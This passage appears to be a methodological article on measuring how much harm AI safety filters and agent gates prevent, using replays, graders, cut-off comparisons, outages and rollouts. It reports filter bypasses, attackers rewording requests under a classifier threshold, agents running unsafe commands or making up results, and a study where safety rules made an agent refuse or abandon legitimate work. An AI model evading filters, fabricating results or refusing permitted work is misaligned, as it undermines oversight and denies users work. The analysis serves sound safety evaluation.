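Here, the formula gives (0.702 + 0.863 − 1) / (0.984 + 0.863 − 1) = 66.7%, or 800 of the 1,200 responses. To estimate the two error rates in the formula, the company needs people to label some of the responses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives how much uncertainty those labels add. If experts label a random 300 of the 1,200 responses, the corrected count has a margin of error of about ±36.

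*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the correction becomes fragile with a poor grader, because the denominator approaches zero as the grader's accuracy approaches chance. If the company overestimates the specificity by 5 percentage points, the corrected count becomes 822 with the grader above and 857 with a grader whose sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 70%.

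Overestimates like this are likely if the company takes the error rates from a public test set. Many blocked requests are attempts to trick the model, and graders do badly on the responses to such attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated graders with thousands of human labels on responses to attacks and finds them only slightly better than chance on average. Many attacks appeared to succeed only because the grader was wrong. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds graders better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than at spotting bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tests graders on 35,508 responses in Chinese and finds that none is best on every measure.

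A language model used as a grader may also refuse to grade some responses. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, one grader disproportionately refused to judge bad responses because of its own safety filter. If the company's grader refused 100 of the 800 harmful responses and the company counted them as harmless, it would report 700. If the company instead excluded those 100 and scaled up the count from the rest, it would report about 764, which is also too low.

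With only 1,200 responses, the simplest solution is for experts to read them all. The company doesn't need to regrade the responses to the 98,800 passed requests, because they are the same with the filter on or off, so any grading errors cancel. Errors might not cancel in a comparison of screened with unscreened traffic. If the grader wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless responses in one group and 1.3% in the other, that 0.3-point difference would exceed the trust-adjusted estimate of 0.21 points.

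### Replay combined with a small experiment

Replay is enough when a grader can judge the outcome from the response. Other outcomes, such as whether the user was satisfied or caused damage, also depend on who receives it. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that replay and a small randomised experiment together identify the average of such an outcome. Write x for the request with its context, and m for a response. For the filter, their formula becomes

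E[Y0 | x] = average of r(x, m) over the replayed responses m

where r(x, m) is the average outcome in the experiment when someone who sent x received m.

In the proof, randomisation makes the choice of treatment unrelated to hidden user traits. In a single exchange, the response is also unrelated to those traits once the request and its context are fixed. This makes r a fair score for any response, and re-running the blocked requests without the filter produces the responses to score.

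This argument does not rely on the large, confounded log. The log can only reduce the estimation error, for instance by supplying a first guess that the experiment then corrects. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six estimators, most of which use the log, on partly simulated data and on summarisation and coding tasks. No estimator was best in every test.

The theorem gives an average over everyone in the experiment. To get the ETT, the company would have to run the experiment on screened requests, because screened users may do different things with the same response than other users would. For downstream harm, replay would then give the 1.0%, and the experiment would give the 0.5% that the front-door formula got wrong.

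In practice, the experiment couldn't measure that 0.5%. The earlier holdout of 9,500 requests would deliver about 95 harmful responses, which would lead to about half a case of damage on average, so the company would probably see none. The theorem also requires the experiment to include responses like those in the replay, so some users would have to receive harmful ones. The experiment is more useful for measuring common and harmless outcomes, such as how much a wrong block annoys people.

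### Replaying agents

An agent takes many steps, and a filter can intervene at any of them. Zhao and colleagues study a *gate* that scores each action an agent proposes. It can run the action, stop the agent, or refuse the action and let the agent try something else. They start from a log in which every action ran and ask what a stricter gate would have done. Recomputing the gate's decisions step by step sorts the logged runs into three groups:

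- *Agreeing*: the new gate would have allowed every action, so the log already shows the outcome.
- *Stopped*: the gate would have ended the run, so the outcome is whatever had happened by then, plus a cost that the company assigns to stopping.
- *Continuing*: the gate would have refused an action and the agent would have carried on, which the log can't show.

A company evaluating an existing filter has the opposite problem, because its log comes from the stricter system and it wants to know what the looser one would have done. The outcome is the same under both systems for the 98,800 requests that passed. The 1,200 blocked requests are all continuing cases, meaning that without the filter they would have gone on to a response that the log doesn't contain. Zhao and colleagues conclude that judging a looser gate from a stricter gate's log requires further evidence, such as reruns or bounds.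 They advise companies to collect logs under the most permissive gate that is safe, since more questions can be answered from logs about tightening a gate than about loosening it.

The main test used 7,200 runs of a coding agent in a sandbox. Harm meant breaking any of four rules, such as the ban on changing files outside the workspace. The test evaluated two gates that refuse actions but allow retries. To be approved, a gate had to keep the harm rate to at most 25% while the agent still completed at least 37% of its tasks, with both limits met after allowing for sampling error.

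| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate would refuse an action | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, after rerunning the refused cases | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision from reruns and from live runs | Reject | Approve |

Zhao and colleagues couldn't make either decision from the log alone, because both ranges include 25%. More runs of the same kind wouldn't have helped, since the agent in the log was never refused. They had saved the sandbox's state before each high-scoring action, so they could restart the agent from the point of refusal. They reran 1,032 cases for the first gate and 2,929 for the second, using 15% as many agent calls as testing both gates live on every task.

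Simply treating every refusal as the end of the run would have wrongly put the first gate just under the limit, with a harm rate of 24.5% when its live rate was 28.8%. The rerun estimates were slightly too optimistic in all four of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. The agents came from one family of open models and weren't trying to evade oversight, so a deceptive agent could produce larger errors.

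Zhao and colleagues also show the value of recording *when* harm occurred. If a log records only that a run caused harm, nobody can tell whether a gate that stopped the run halfway would have prevented it. With harm recorded at each step of 300 runs, they could guarantee that a stopping gate's harm rate was at most 6.4%. Without the step-by-step record, the lowest limit they could guarantee was 15.9%.

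Chat filters raise the same issue when the company counts conversations instead of requests. Suppose 800 blocked conversations would have contained a harmful response without the filter, but in 150 of them the user had already received one before the block. The filter then prevented only 650 conversations from containing any harmful response.

Agents can do damage during a replay, so the company can't let them act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. At first, a model trying to pick the real run from a pair mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original run, a copy of the code, examples of past tool results and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

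A sandbox can also catch grading errors. *Lumen-bench* (2026) runs stored tool calls on a simulated system to see what they would change. A call that filters job applicants may look discriminatory to a grader but have no effect because the field it filters by doesn't exist.

### Guardrails that add harm

Running the same task with and without a safeguard can reveal harm that the safeguard causes. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) did this for a set of written rules that warn a coding agent against past mistakes. Claude Code, using Claude Haiku 4.5, ran each of 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Each task included a trap, such as an unsafe instruction or a missing file.

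The rules cut the share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as unsafe commands or made-up results, from 69.0% to 26.7%. In 41 tasks, the agent behaved abnormally only without the rules, and in 3 only with them. Reviewers who read the runs judged that the rules had prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 of 300 cases and caused it in 7. The agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of the runs with the rules and in none of the runs without them.

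The evidence that the rules sometimes caused harm is weak. Suppose a task had a 10% chance of going wrong on every run, with or without the rules. Over three runs with the rules and three without, it would go wrong only with the rules about 20% of the time, so chance could easily explain 3 such tasks in 100. The reviewers' 7 cases are better evidence, but the reviewers could see which runs had the rules. Because the agent reads the rules, they can affect everything it does, whereas a blocking filter affects only what it blocks.

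If the filter falls back to a weaker model, the company can make the same comparison between the weaker model's logged answers and replays of the stronger model. In the earlier fallback example, this would show that the filter prevented 700 harmful responses and caused 20, whereas the ETT shows only the net figure of 680. The company would have to replay each request several times to avoid mistaking some of the models' random variation for harm caused or prevented.

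### The user's next step

A replay ends after one response, but the user might have continued. Suppose half of the 800 harmful responses would have led the user to ask for one more harmful detail and get it. The filter would then have prevented 1,200 harmful responses, including 400 to follow-up requests that users never sent. A replay can also overcount, because some users may have rephrased a blocked request and gotten an answer anyway.

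Williams and colleagues also replay only one response. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. That is somewhat reassuring about everyday misbehaviour, but less so about attackers who build up to a dangerous request over several messages. A company could have another language model play the user, but that would require guessing what the user wanted, which a single-response replay avoids.

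Replay can't measure downstream harm because nobody receives the responses. It would give the same result, 800, in all three earlier scenarios, where the filter prevented zero, one, or five cases of serious damage.

### What the log has to store

Zhao and colleagues prove a general rule that two cases may look identical in a log only if they contribute equally to the answer. A blocked request's contribution is its chance of getting a harmful response with the filter off.

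Two requests with the same wording but different attached files can have different chances, so the log has to include the files. The company can delete the senders' identities before the replay, because the chance depends only on the full input. It also doesn't need the random seeds, which only matter for reproducing a particular response.

| What to store | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Whether the filter was in force, and its verdict | To find the blocked requests and count the screened ones |
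| The system prompt, earlier messages, files, memory and search results | To give the model the same input |
| The model version, its settings and the serving software | To give the same chance of a harmful response |
| Anything the user received before or instead of the full response | To grade the outcome with the filter on |
| For agents, the state of files and tools just before the block | To restart from the same point |
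| A random sample of other requests with their live responses | To check the replay against known outcomes |

Storing all this conflicts with privacy promises. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, point out that major AI platforms offer settings with no data retention or with restricted human review. They trained separate models to predict whether a filter's decision was right without anyone reading the request. For one of the three filters they tested, the predictor judged 84% of decisions correctly, compared with 58% for trusting the filter every time. But when the predictor saw only a scrambled fingerprint of the request, the gain over trusting the filter was at most about 3 percentage points. Knowing that a request deserved blocking also doesn't establish whether the model would have helped with it.

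A company that can't keep the text of blocked requests could run the replay immediately. When the filter blocks a request, the model writes its full response where the user can't see it, a grader scores it, and the company keeps only the score. This ensures that the model version and context match, and it adds little computing because the filter blocks only 0.12% of requests. But the company couldn't check the grader's work later without the text, so it would need permission to keep at least a sample.

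Some contracts may forbid even this. Suppose they cover 300 of the 1,200 blocked requests, and replays of the other 900 give 600 harmful responses. The filter then prevented between 600 and 900 harmful responses, and the ETT is between −0.60 and −0.90. If the missing 300 requests resemble the rest, the estimate is 800 again, but customers who pay for strict privacy may send quite different requests from other customers.

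## Score cut-offs, outages and staged rollouts

A company may be unable to replay its blocked requests because it no longer has their text or the model that would have answered them. It may also be unwilling to switch its filter off on purpose. Its records may still contain cases where the filter was on or off for reasons that had little to do with what the user wanted. For example, a request may have scored just below the cut-off for blocking, the filter may have crashed for an afternoon, or one group of customers may have received the filter a month before another.

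### Requests on either side of a cut-off

Under a fixed routing rule, no unscreened request has the same score as a screened one, but some have nearly the same score. In the invented log, the router screens low-trust requests that score at least 40. Requests scoring just under 40 are about as dangerous as those scoring 40, but only the latter are screened. *Regression discontinuity* compares the harm rates on either side of the cut-off and attributes any sudden jump there to the filter.

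Suppose the harm rate of low-trust requests climbs gradually with the score, reaches 0.6% just below 40, and drops to 0.3% just above it. The filter then lowers the harm rate by 0.3 percentage points at the cut-off. Hidden intent doesn't bias this estimate as long as it also changes gradually with the score, because it is almost equally common on both sides of the cut-off.

Few requests score close to any cut-off, so the estimate is imprecise. With 10,000 requests on each side, about 60 harmful responses on one side and 30 on the other give a difference of about 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.19. A wider window includes more requests, but those requests differ more in how dangerous they are. Analysts usually fit a line on each side and give the most weight to the requests nearest the cut-off.

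The filter's blocking threshold is a second cut-off. Requests scoring just below it pass, so a grader can read the responses. If 20% of those responses are harmful, about 20% of the requests just above the threshold would have produced harmful responses.

Both comparisons fail if something else changes at the same score, such as the model's instructions. They also fail if users can reword their requests to score below the cut-off. Suppose 300 requests fall just below the cut-off and 60 of them get harmful responses. Attackers then reword blocked requests until another 100 get through, 80 of them with harmful responses. The harm rate just below the cut-off rises from 20% to 35% (140 of 400) and no longer describes the requests just above it. Justin McCrary devised a test for the pile-up of requests that such rewording would leave just below the cut-off.

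### When the cut-off only changes the odds

In a *sharp* design, everything above the cut-off gets the treatment and nothing below it does. In a *fuzzy* design, crossing the cut-off only makes the treatment more likely. For instance, a second check may block some requests that score below the threshold, while an exemption lets some vetted customers through above it. The effect is then a ratio of two jumps:

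effect at the cut-off = (E[Y | just above] − E[Y | just below]) / (E[B | just above] − E[B | just below])

Suppose the share of requests the filter blocks jumps from 10% to 85% at the score threshold, while the share of harmful responses falls from 18% to 3%. Dividing the 15-point fall by the 75-point jump gives 0.2, so blocking a request lowers its chance of a harmful response by 20 percentage points on average.

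This average covers only requests that would be blocked on one side of the threshold and allowed on the other. Requests from exempt customers are allowed on both sides, and requests that the second check catches are blocked on both sides, so neither group contributes to the jumps. The formula also assumes that crossing the threshold never makes a block less likely and affects harm only through the block.

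### The Facebook study

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, by Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), is the largest application to automated moderation. They studied 412 million public comments that 1.3 million adult US users wrote in English on Facebook between June and August 2022. They avoided a randomised experiment, which would have carried the same risks as a filter holdout.

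A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. If the score passed a first threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. If it passed a second, higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author. Repeat offenders also couldn't post for a day. User reports and other automated systems could override either threshold, so the design was fuzzy.

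For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then counted the comments the user posted over the next 7 to 28 days, and how many of those Facebook hid or deleted. They did the same for threads, starting from the first such comment under each post.

| Effect of deletion | Change in later interventions | Change in later comments |
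|---|---|---|
| First offenders, 7 days | −0.12 | −4.6 |
| First offenders, 28 days | −0.19 | −2.0 (not significant) |
| Repeat offenders, 28 days | −0.28 | −9.8 (not significant) |
| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | −0.95 | −13.2 |
| The same, other participants only | −0.88 | −7.4 |
| Longer threads | +2.3 (not significant) | +43 (not significant) |

First offenders just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 later interventions in seven days, so deletion cut the number by about half. The comparable figure for short threads was 1.5 interventions per thread. Most of the reduction there seems to have come from people other than the author of the comment Facebook deleted, so deleting a comment may keep others in the thread from breaking the rules.

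Hiding a comment had no significant effect in any comparison. For first offenders, the seven-day estimate ruled out a reduction of more than about 0.01 interventions.

The design passed the usual checks. Scores didn't cluster on either side of the thresholds, modest changes to the window made little difference to the results, and the same analysis showed no effect on people's behavior before the comment.

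Horta Ribeiro and colleagues list several limits. The results apply only at the two thresholds, and hiding might work better at another one. Comments just below the deletion threshold were already hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding and may understate the effect of deleting a comment rather than leaving it up. All the users were in the United States.

They conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. The evidence that it didn't deter commenting is weak, since the 28-day estimate for first offenders is compatible with anything from 10 fewer comments to 6 more. The finding on rule-breaking relies on counting Facebook's own interventions, which would also fall if people learned to phrase threats so that the classifier missed them.

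The study also measures a different benefit from the one in the running example. It counts what people did after a deletion and leaves out any harm the deleted comment itself would have done.

### From the cut-off to all screened requests

In the invented log, 20% of the blocks at the threshold prevented a harmful response, compared with 67% of all blocks. An analyst who applied the 20% to all 1,200 blocks would report 240 prevented responses instead of 800, and an ETT of −0.24 instead of −0.80. Requests at the threshold are borderline cases, while many of the other blocked requests scored far above it.

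The 20% is still the right figure for deciding whether to move the threshold slightly. Lowering the threshold a little would prevent about one harmful response for every five extra blocks.

According to *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), a review of the method, learning about effects away from the cut-off requires further assumptions. *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2024) compares two kinds of assumption. *Smoothness* limits how fast the outcome can change with the score, and is most informative near the cut-off. If the harm rate can change by at most 0.2 percentage points per point of score, the unfiltered harm rate for low-trust requests must lie between 0.4% and 0.8% at a score of 41, but could be anywhere from 0% to 8.6% at 80. *Monotonicity* assumes that the outcome never falls as the score rises, and can stay informative further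 from the cut-off.

For a score built to track danger, it is reasonable to assume that the rate of harmful responses without the filter doesn't fall as the score rises. Low-trust requests scoring just below 40 produce harmful responses 0.6% of the time, so the 80,000 screened low-trust requests would have produced at least 480 without the filter. The cut-off for high-trust requests is 80. If their rate just below it is 0.3%, the 20,000 screened high-trust requests would have produced at least 60. Together that is at least 540 harmful responses. With the filter on there were 200, so it prevented at least 340.

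The two cut-offs also help the analyst estimate harm at scores between 40 and 80, where the company screens low-trust requests and leaves high-trust ones alone. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) describes this as a multi-cutoff design, and *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) shows how to use it. The analyst assumes that the gap between the two groups' unfiltered harm rates is the same at every score in the range. At a score of 40, those rates are 0.6% for low trust and, say, 0.1% for high trust, a gap of 0.5 points. Adding that gap to the 0.2% rate for high-trust requests scoring 40 to 79 gives an estimate of 0.7% for low-trust requests in that range, or 420 harmful responses. The true number is 480, and using the high-trust rate without adding the gap gave 120.

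This method requires the gap between the two groups to be constant only for outcomes without the filter. The filter can therefore work better on one group than on the other, which makes the method well suited to estimating the ETT.

| Assumption | Harmful responses prevented |
|---|---|
| Every block is like the blocks at the threshold | 240 |
| Within a trust tier, unfiltered harm never falls as the score rises | at least 340 |
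| The same, and the gap between tiers is constant from 40 to 80 | at least 440 |
| The truth in the invented log | 800 |

The minimum stays well below 800 because the two cut-offs provide little information about scores above 80, where over half of the harm would have occurred. *Extrapolating Away from the Cutoff in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) lists other assumptions, which also give ranges rather than single values.

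Monotonicity may not hold for a filter. A request for a nerve agent recipe in plain words would get a very high score, but the model itself would probably refuse it. If most of the highest-scoring requests are like this, unfiltered harm falls at the top of the scale, 340 is no longer a safe minimum, and even the estimate of 240 could be too high. A company that can replay blocked requests could check this by running a few dozen of the highest-scoring ones through the model without the filter.

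The review also describes an approach by Rokkanen that uses several measures of one underlying trait. A filter with a probe and a classifier gives each request two scores, and each score might be a noisy measure of how dangerous the request is. The approach requires that, among equally dangerous requests, the scores are unrelated to the outcome. Disguised wording probably breaks this requirement, because it can lower both scores and make the model more likely to help.

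### Outages

When a filter crashes, the requests it would have screened go through unfiltered. If the router keeps recording which requests it selects for screening, the outage works like an unplanned holdout, and the analyst can compare requests selected during the outage with those selected at other times.

The comparison is fair only if the outage was unrelated to the traffic. A flood of automated attacks might crash the filter, and the requests during the crash would then be worse than usual. Word of a long outage can also spread and attract people who want to exploit the outage.

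Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used outages to study ClueBot NG, a program that undoes vandalism on the English-language Wikipedia. The bot went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. During these outages, bad edits took almost twice as long to undo. At first a smaller share of edits was undone, but other bots and people eventually dealt with the rest.

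Those outages show what the bot adds on top of the other safeguards, and an outage in an AI company's filter would do the same. The model would still refuse some requests, and the company could still ban accounts afterwards. But later correction helps less with an AI model, because a user who has read a harmful response can keep it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a far longer lapse, in which Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover conversations with contractors for eleven months. Despite their number, these chats are a poor guide to the ETT because contractors are unlikely to want the same things as the members of the public whose requests set off the filter.

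### Difference-in-differences

A company often brings in a filter for part of its traffic and leaves the rest alone. *Difference-in-differences* takes the change in harm in the filtered part and subtracts the change in the other part over the same period:

ETT = (after − before, screened group) − (after − before, unscreened group)

The formula depends on *parallel trends*, which means that without the filter, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that the groups can differ in their level of harm, as long as the difference stays the same over time. Hidden intent therefore doesn't bias the estimate if it raises harm in the screened group by a constant amount.

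The method also requires *no anticipation*, meaning that the filter had no effect before it started. This assumption would fail if users hurried to send dangerous requests after the filter was announced but before it started.

*Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) gives the same formula and notes that it identifies the effect on the treated. The analyst uses the unscreened group's trend to estimate what the screened group's rate would have been without the filter, which is the missing rate in the ETT. The calculation doesn't show what the filter would do to the unscreened group.

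To apply this to the invented log, the company needs to know which group each earlier request belongs to. It can find out by running its current router over stored requests from before the filter existed. The table shows two possible histories, each ending with the harm rates in the log.

| Invented running example | Screened kind, before | Unscreened kind, before | Screened, after | Unscreened, after | Estimated ETT |
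|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered harm rose by 0.02 points in both | 0.98% | 0.08% | 0.20% | 0.10% | −0.80 |
| Unfiltered harm doubled in both | 0.50% | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.10% | −0.35 |

The true effect is −0.80 in both rows. In the second, harm grew by the same *proportion* in each group, so it rose by more percentage points in the group that started higher. Subtracting the changes then misses more than half of the benefit, whereas doubling 0.50% would have given the correct missing rate of 1.0%. It's impossible to tell which kind of trend applies from a single month of earlier data, but several months might be enough if harm was already changing in both groups.

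How the company chose the traffic also matters. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out which ways of selecting people for treatment are compatible with parallel trends. They find that the less an analyst assumes about selection, the more they have to assume about how outcomes behave over time. They test their approach on the job-training programme that LaLonde studied, among others.

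The risk of a wrong estimate is greatest when the company uses recent events to choose which accounts to screen. For example, it might screen every account that had an unusually bad week. Some of those weeks would have been bad by chance, so harm would have fallen the next week even without the filter, and the method would wrongly count that fall as harm prevented. Choosing accounts by product or region is safer because these rarely change from week to week.

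Parallel trends may be more believable among similar requests. *Difference-in-Differences when Parallel Trends Holds Conditional on Covariates* (2024) estimates a separate trend for each kind of untreated unit, then averages those trends, weighting each by that kind's share of the treated group. Like adjustment, this requires overlap and variables that the filter doesn't affect. For example, a company that filters all its biology requests can't estimate the trend for unfiltered ones.

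### The changes to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic changed the filters on Claude Fable 5 twice in the summer of 2026, but neither change would be a good basis for a difference-in-differences study, even for someone with the company's logs.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass the filter and get the model to find software vulnerabilities. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

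The suspension removed the model along with the filter, so it produced no unfiltered responses and can't be treated as a filter outage. An analyst could instead compare coding requests with, say, legal ones before and after the suspension. The "before" period would be the first three days of a much-anticipated release, when many users were probably just trying the model out. The publicity may then have brought in people who wanted to test the model's weak points, and who would have sent coding requests rather than legal ones. Even if the trends were parallel, the comparison would only measure the effect of the new filter relative to the old one.

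The 99% figure doesn't measure prevented harm either. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found in its own tests that this model could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the one working demonstration of an attack. The classifier may therefore have prevented almost no harm by blocking those requests.

The second change loosened the filter. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained that harmless requests set off the filter and that sessions stopped midway. On 7 August, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research content, but published no miss rate.

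An 85% cut in fallbacks could leave the amount of harm prevented unchanged or reduce it sharply. Suppose a biology filter used to stop 10,000 requests, of which 40 would have led to harmful responses, and stops 1,500 after its classifier is retrained. If the requests it no longer stops are all harmless, it still prevents all 40 harmful responses. If they are a random sample, it prevents about 6.

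A company that loosens a filter can measure how many harmful responses the dropped blocks were preventing. It can keep the old classifier running in a shadow deployment and grade the responses to requests that only the old classifier would have blocked. This method doesn't measure how many harmful responses the remaining blocks prevent.

### What the fallback figures measure

Most published figures describe how the filters inconvenience users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they affected under 5% of sessions on average, but outside testers saw higher rates on their own tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back in roughly 8% of the tasks in one broad set of tests, and that another tester found it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

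The clearest estimate of how much a filter disrupts legitimate work comes from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model released on 1 September with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points to a 5.1-point gap between them on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributes it to the cybersecurity filter interrupting tasks unrelated to hacking. Differences between users can't explain the gap, because the model and the tasks are the same.

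No comparable figure exists for harm. Producing one would require giving both versions the requests that the filter stops in real traffic and grading the answers. Evaluators can't assume the version with the filter is harmless because, according to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model.

Reported reductions in filter interventions can also be double-counted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists 85% fewer biology interventions among the September changes, along with roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions for some users. But Anthropic's system card says that Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, so the 85% is probably the August reduction reported again. An analyst who counted it as a second reduction would conclude that biology interventions had fallen by 98% in total.

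### Rollouts timed to a threat or a new model

Companies tend to tighten a filter when they expect harm to rise, which is when the parallel-trends assumption is least likely to hold. Suppose a new trick for extracting hacking help spreads online. Without a stricter filter, the share of hacking requests that get harmful responses would have risen from 0.2% to 1.0%, while the share for other requests stayed at 0.05%. The company tightens its hacking filter and keeps the hacking rate at 0.2%. Neither rate changes, so difference-in-differences estimates an effect of zero, although the stricter filter prevented eight harmful responses per thousand hacking requests.

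A new model causes the same problem. According to an Anthropic report quoted by WDBO, a Florida radio station, the company's 2025 models had looser biology safeguards because they fell well short of helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Its newer models are more capable and have stricter safeguards. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for the same reason. Comparing harm before and after such a release mixes the harm a stronger model adds with the harm a stricter filter removes. Trends in harmless subjects can't show how harm would have changed under the old filter, because a more capable model makes biology and hacking requests much more dangerous but has less effect on the danger of requests for legal or travel advice.

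Checking that the two groups had similar trends in earlier months doesn't solve this, since the new threat or model arrives at the same time as the filter. The company can do better by keeping the model fixed and giving a new filter to a random half of its accounts a week before the rest. The order of the rollout is then unrelated to the threat, and no account loses protection it already had. This works when the model is already in use, but when a more dangerous model is launching, the half that waits would have a week of unfiltered access to it.

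## Retries, deterrence and displacement: when filtering one request changes others

Every estimate so far has assumed that a request's outcome depends only on whether the company screened that request. The assumption fails if a blocked user asks again and gets an answer, because the block on the first request led to the second. Statisticians call this *interference*, which means that the treatment of one unit changes the outcome of another. According to *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020), the no-interference assumption follows from what Donald Rubin called the stable unit treatment value assumption. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017) points out that researchers assume no interference so routinely that they often don't state it.

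*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes an experiment that gives better nets to a random sample of fishermen in a village. If fish are scarce, part of their extra catch is fish the others would have caught, so comparing the two groups overstates how much the nets would increase the whole village's catch.

*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) splits an effect into a direct effect on the treated unit and a spillover effect on other units. The 800 prevented responses in the invented log are a direct effect. A company deciding whether to keep its filter needs to know the total of both effects.

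### How each reaction changes the estimates

Suppose the filter blocks 800 users' requests that would have led to harmful responses, but 300 of those users later retry in unscreened traffic and get the same help. The filter then prevented 500 harmful responses, not 800. The 300 successful retries also raise the harm rate of the unscreened requests from 0.10% to 0.13%.

Retries make the filter look more effective to an analyst who adjusts for account trust. If all the retries come from low-trust accounts, the harm rate of unscreened low-trust requests rises from 0.5% to about 0.8%, and the adjusted estimate rises from 210 prevented responses to about 450. If 600 users succeed by retrying instead of 300, the filter prevents only 200 harmful responses, but the adjusted estimate is about 685.

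A holdout of individual requests still gives 800, and so does a replay, because both measure only what happens to the screened request. They can also count the same harm twice. Suppose 100 of the 800 blocks stopped a user's second attempt after the filter had blocked the first. Without the filter, those users would have got their answer on the first attempt, so the filter prevented only 700 harmful responses.

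A block may also deter the user, or other people who hear about it, from sending harmful requests. Suppose deterrence prevents another 200 harmful responses in unscreened low-trust traffic, bringing the total prevented to 1,000. Holdouts and replays miss these 200 because nobody sent the requests. Adjustment does worse because deterrence makes the unscreened traffic look safer, which lowers the adjusted estimate from 210 to about 50.

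Displacement occurs when blocked users get the same help elsewhere, which may be from another company's model, a search engine or a book. If 300 of them do, the filter has prevented 500 harmful responses overall rather than 800, but the company's log is the same either way.

| Invented running example | Prevented overall | Adjusting for trust | Holdout of requests | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
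| Blocks affect no other requests | 800 | 210 | 800 | 800 |
| 300 users retry successfully in unscreened traffic | 500 | 450 | 800 | 800 |
| Blocks deter requests that would have led to 200 more harmful responses | 1,000 | 50 | 800 | 800 |
| 300 users get the help elsewhere | 500 | 210 | 800 | 800 |

Displacement can also look like deterrence when users who leave take their other dangerous requests with them, because harm then falls in the unscreened traffic too. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that toxic language on Parler, a lightly moderated social network, fell after the site tightened its rules. But the paper notes that some users had moved to other fringe sites, which could explain part of the drop.

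### What users do after a refusal

The best evidence on retries concerns refusals by the models themselves. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied real conversations with 15 models, taken from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. A model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so Kireyev could estimate the average effect of a refusal on the users who got one by comparing them with users who got an answer to a very similar prompt.

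Thirteen combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

Users continued only 3,046 of about 22,200 refused conversations, or about one in seven. Of the follow-up messages that contained text, 58% retried or rephrased the request, and another 20% escalated, for instance with threats or manipulation. Users therefore tried again right after the refusal in roughly one in ten refused conversations.

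That is well below the 300 in 800 in the invented example, but it leaves out anyone who tried again in a new conversation. Many people may have done so, since 93% of the conversations in the largest data set came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. Kireyev also set a low bar for counting a prompt as risky, so most users who sent one were probably less determined than someone planning serious harm.

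For one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals seemed to make users 8.2 points *more* likely to continue. The estimate fell to 1.9 points when Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, so much of the apparent increase came from the same people persisting.

Users could react differently to filters. Kireyev's logs contain no fallbacks, and the users of these research platforms were often enthusiasts and testers. Refusals were also rare, at around 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, according to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). The same method would not work on a filter that takes only the request as input and applies a fixed threshold, because identical requests always get the same result.

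Some retries are harmless. Anthropic tells users of its Fable models that they can edit a blocked message and try again, which helps people whose innocent requests set off the filter. A retry that gets an answer therefore reduces the harm the filter prevented only if the answer is harmful. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

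### Hidden and visible safeguards

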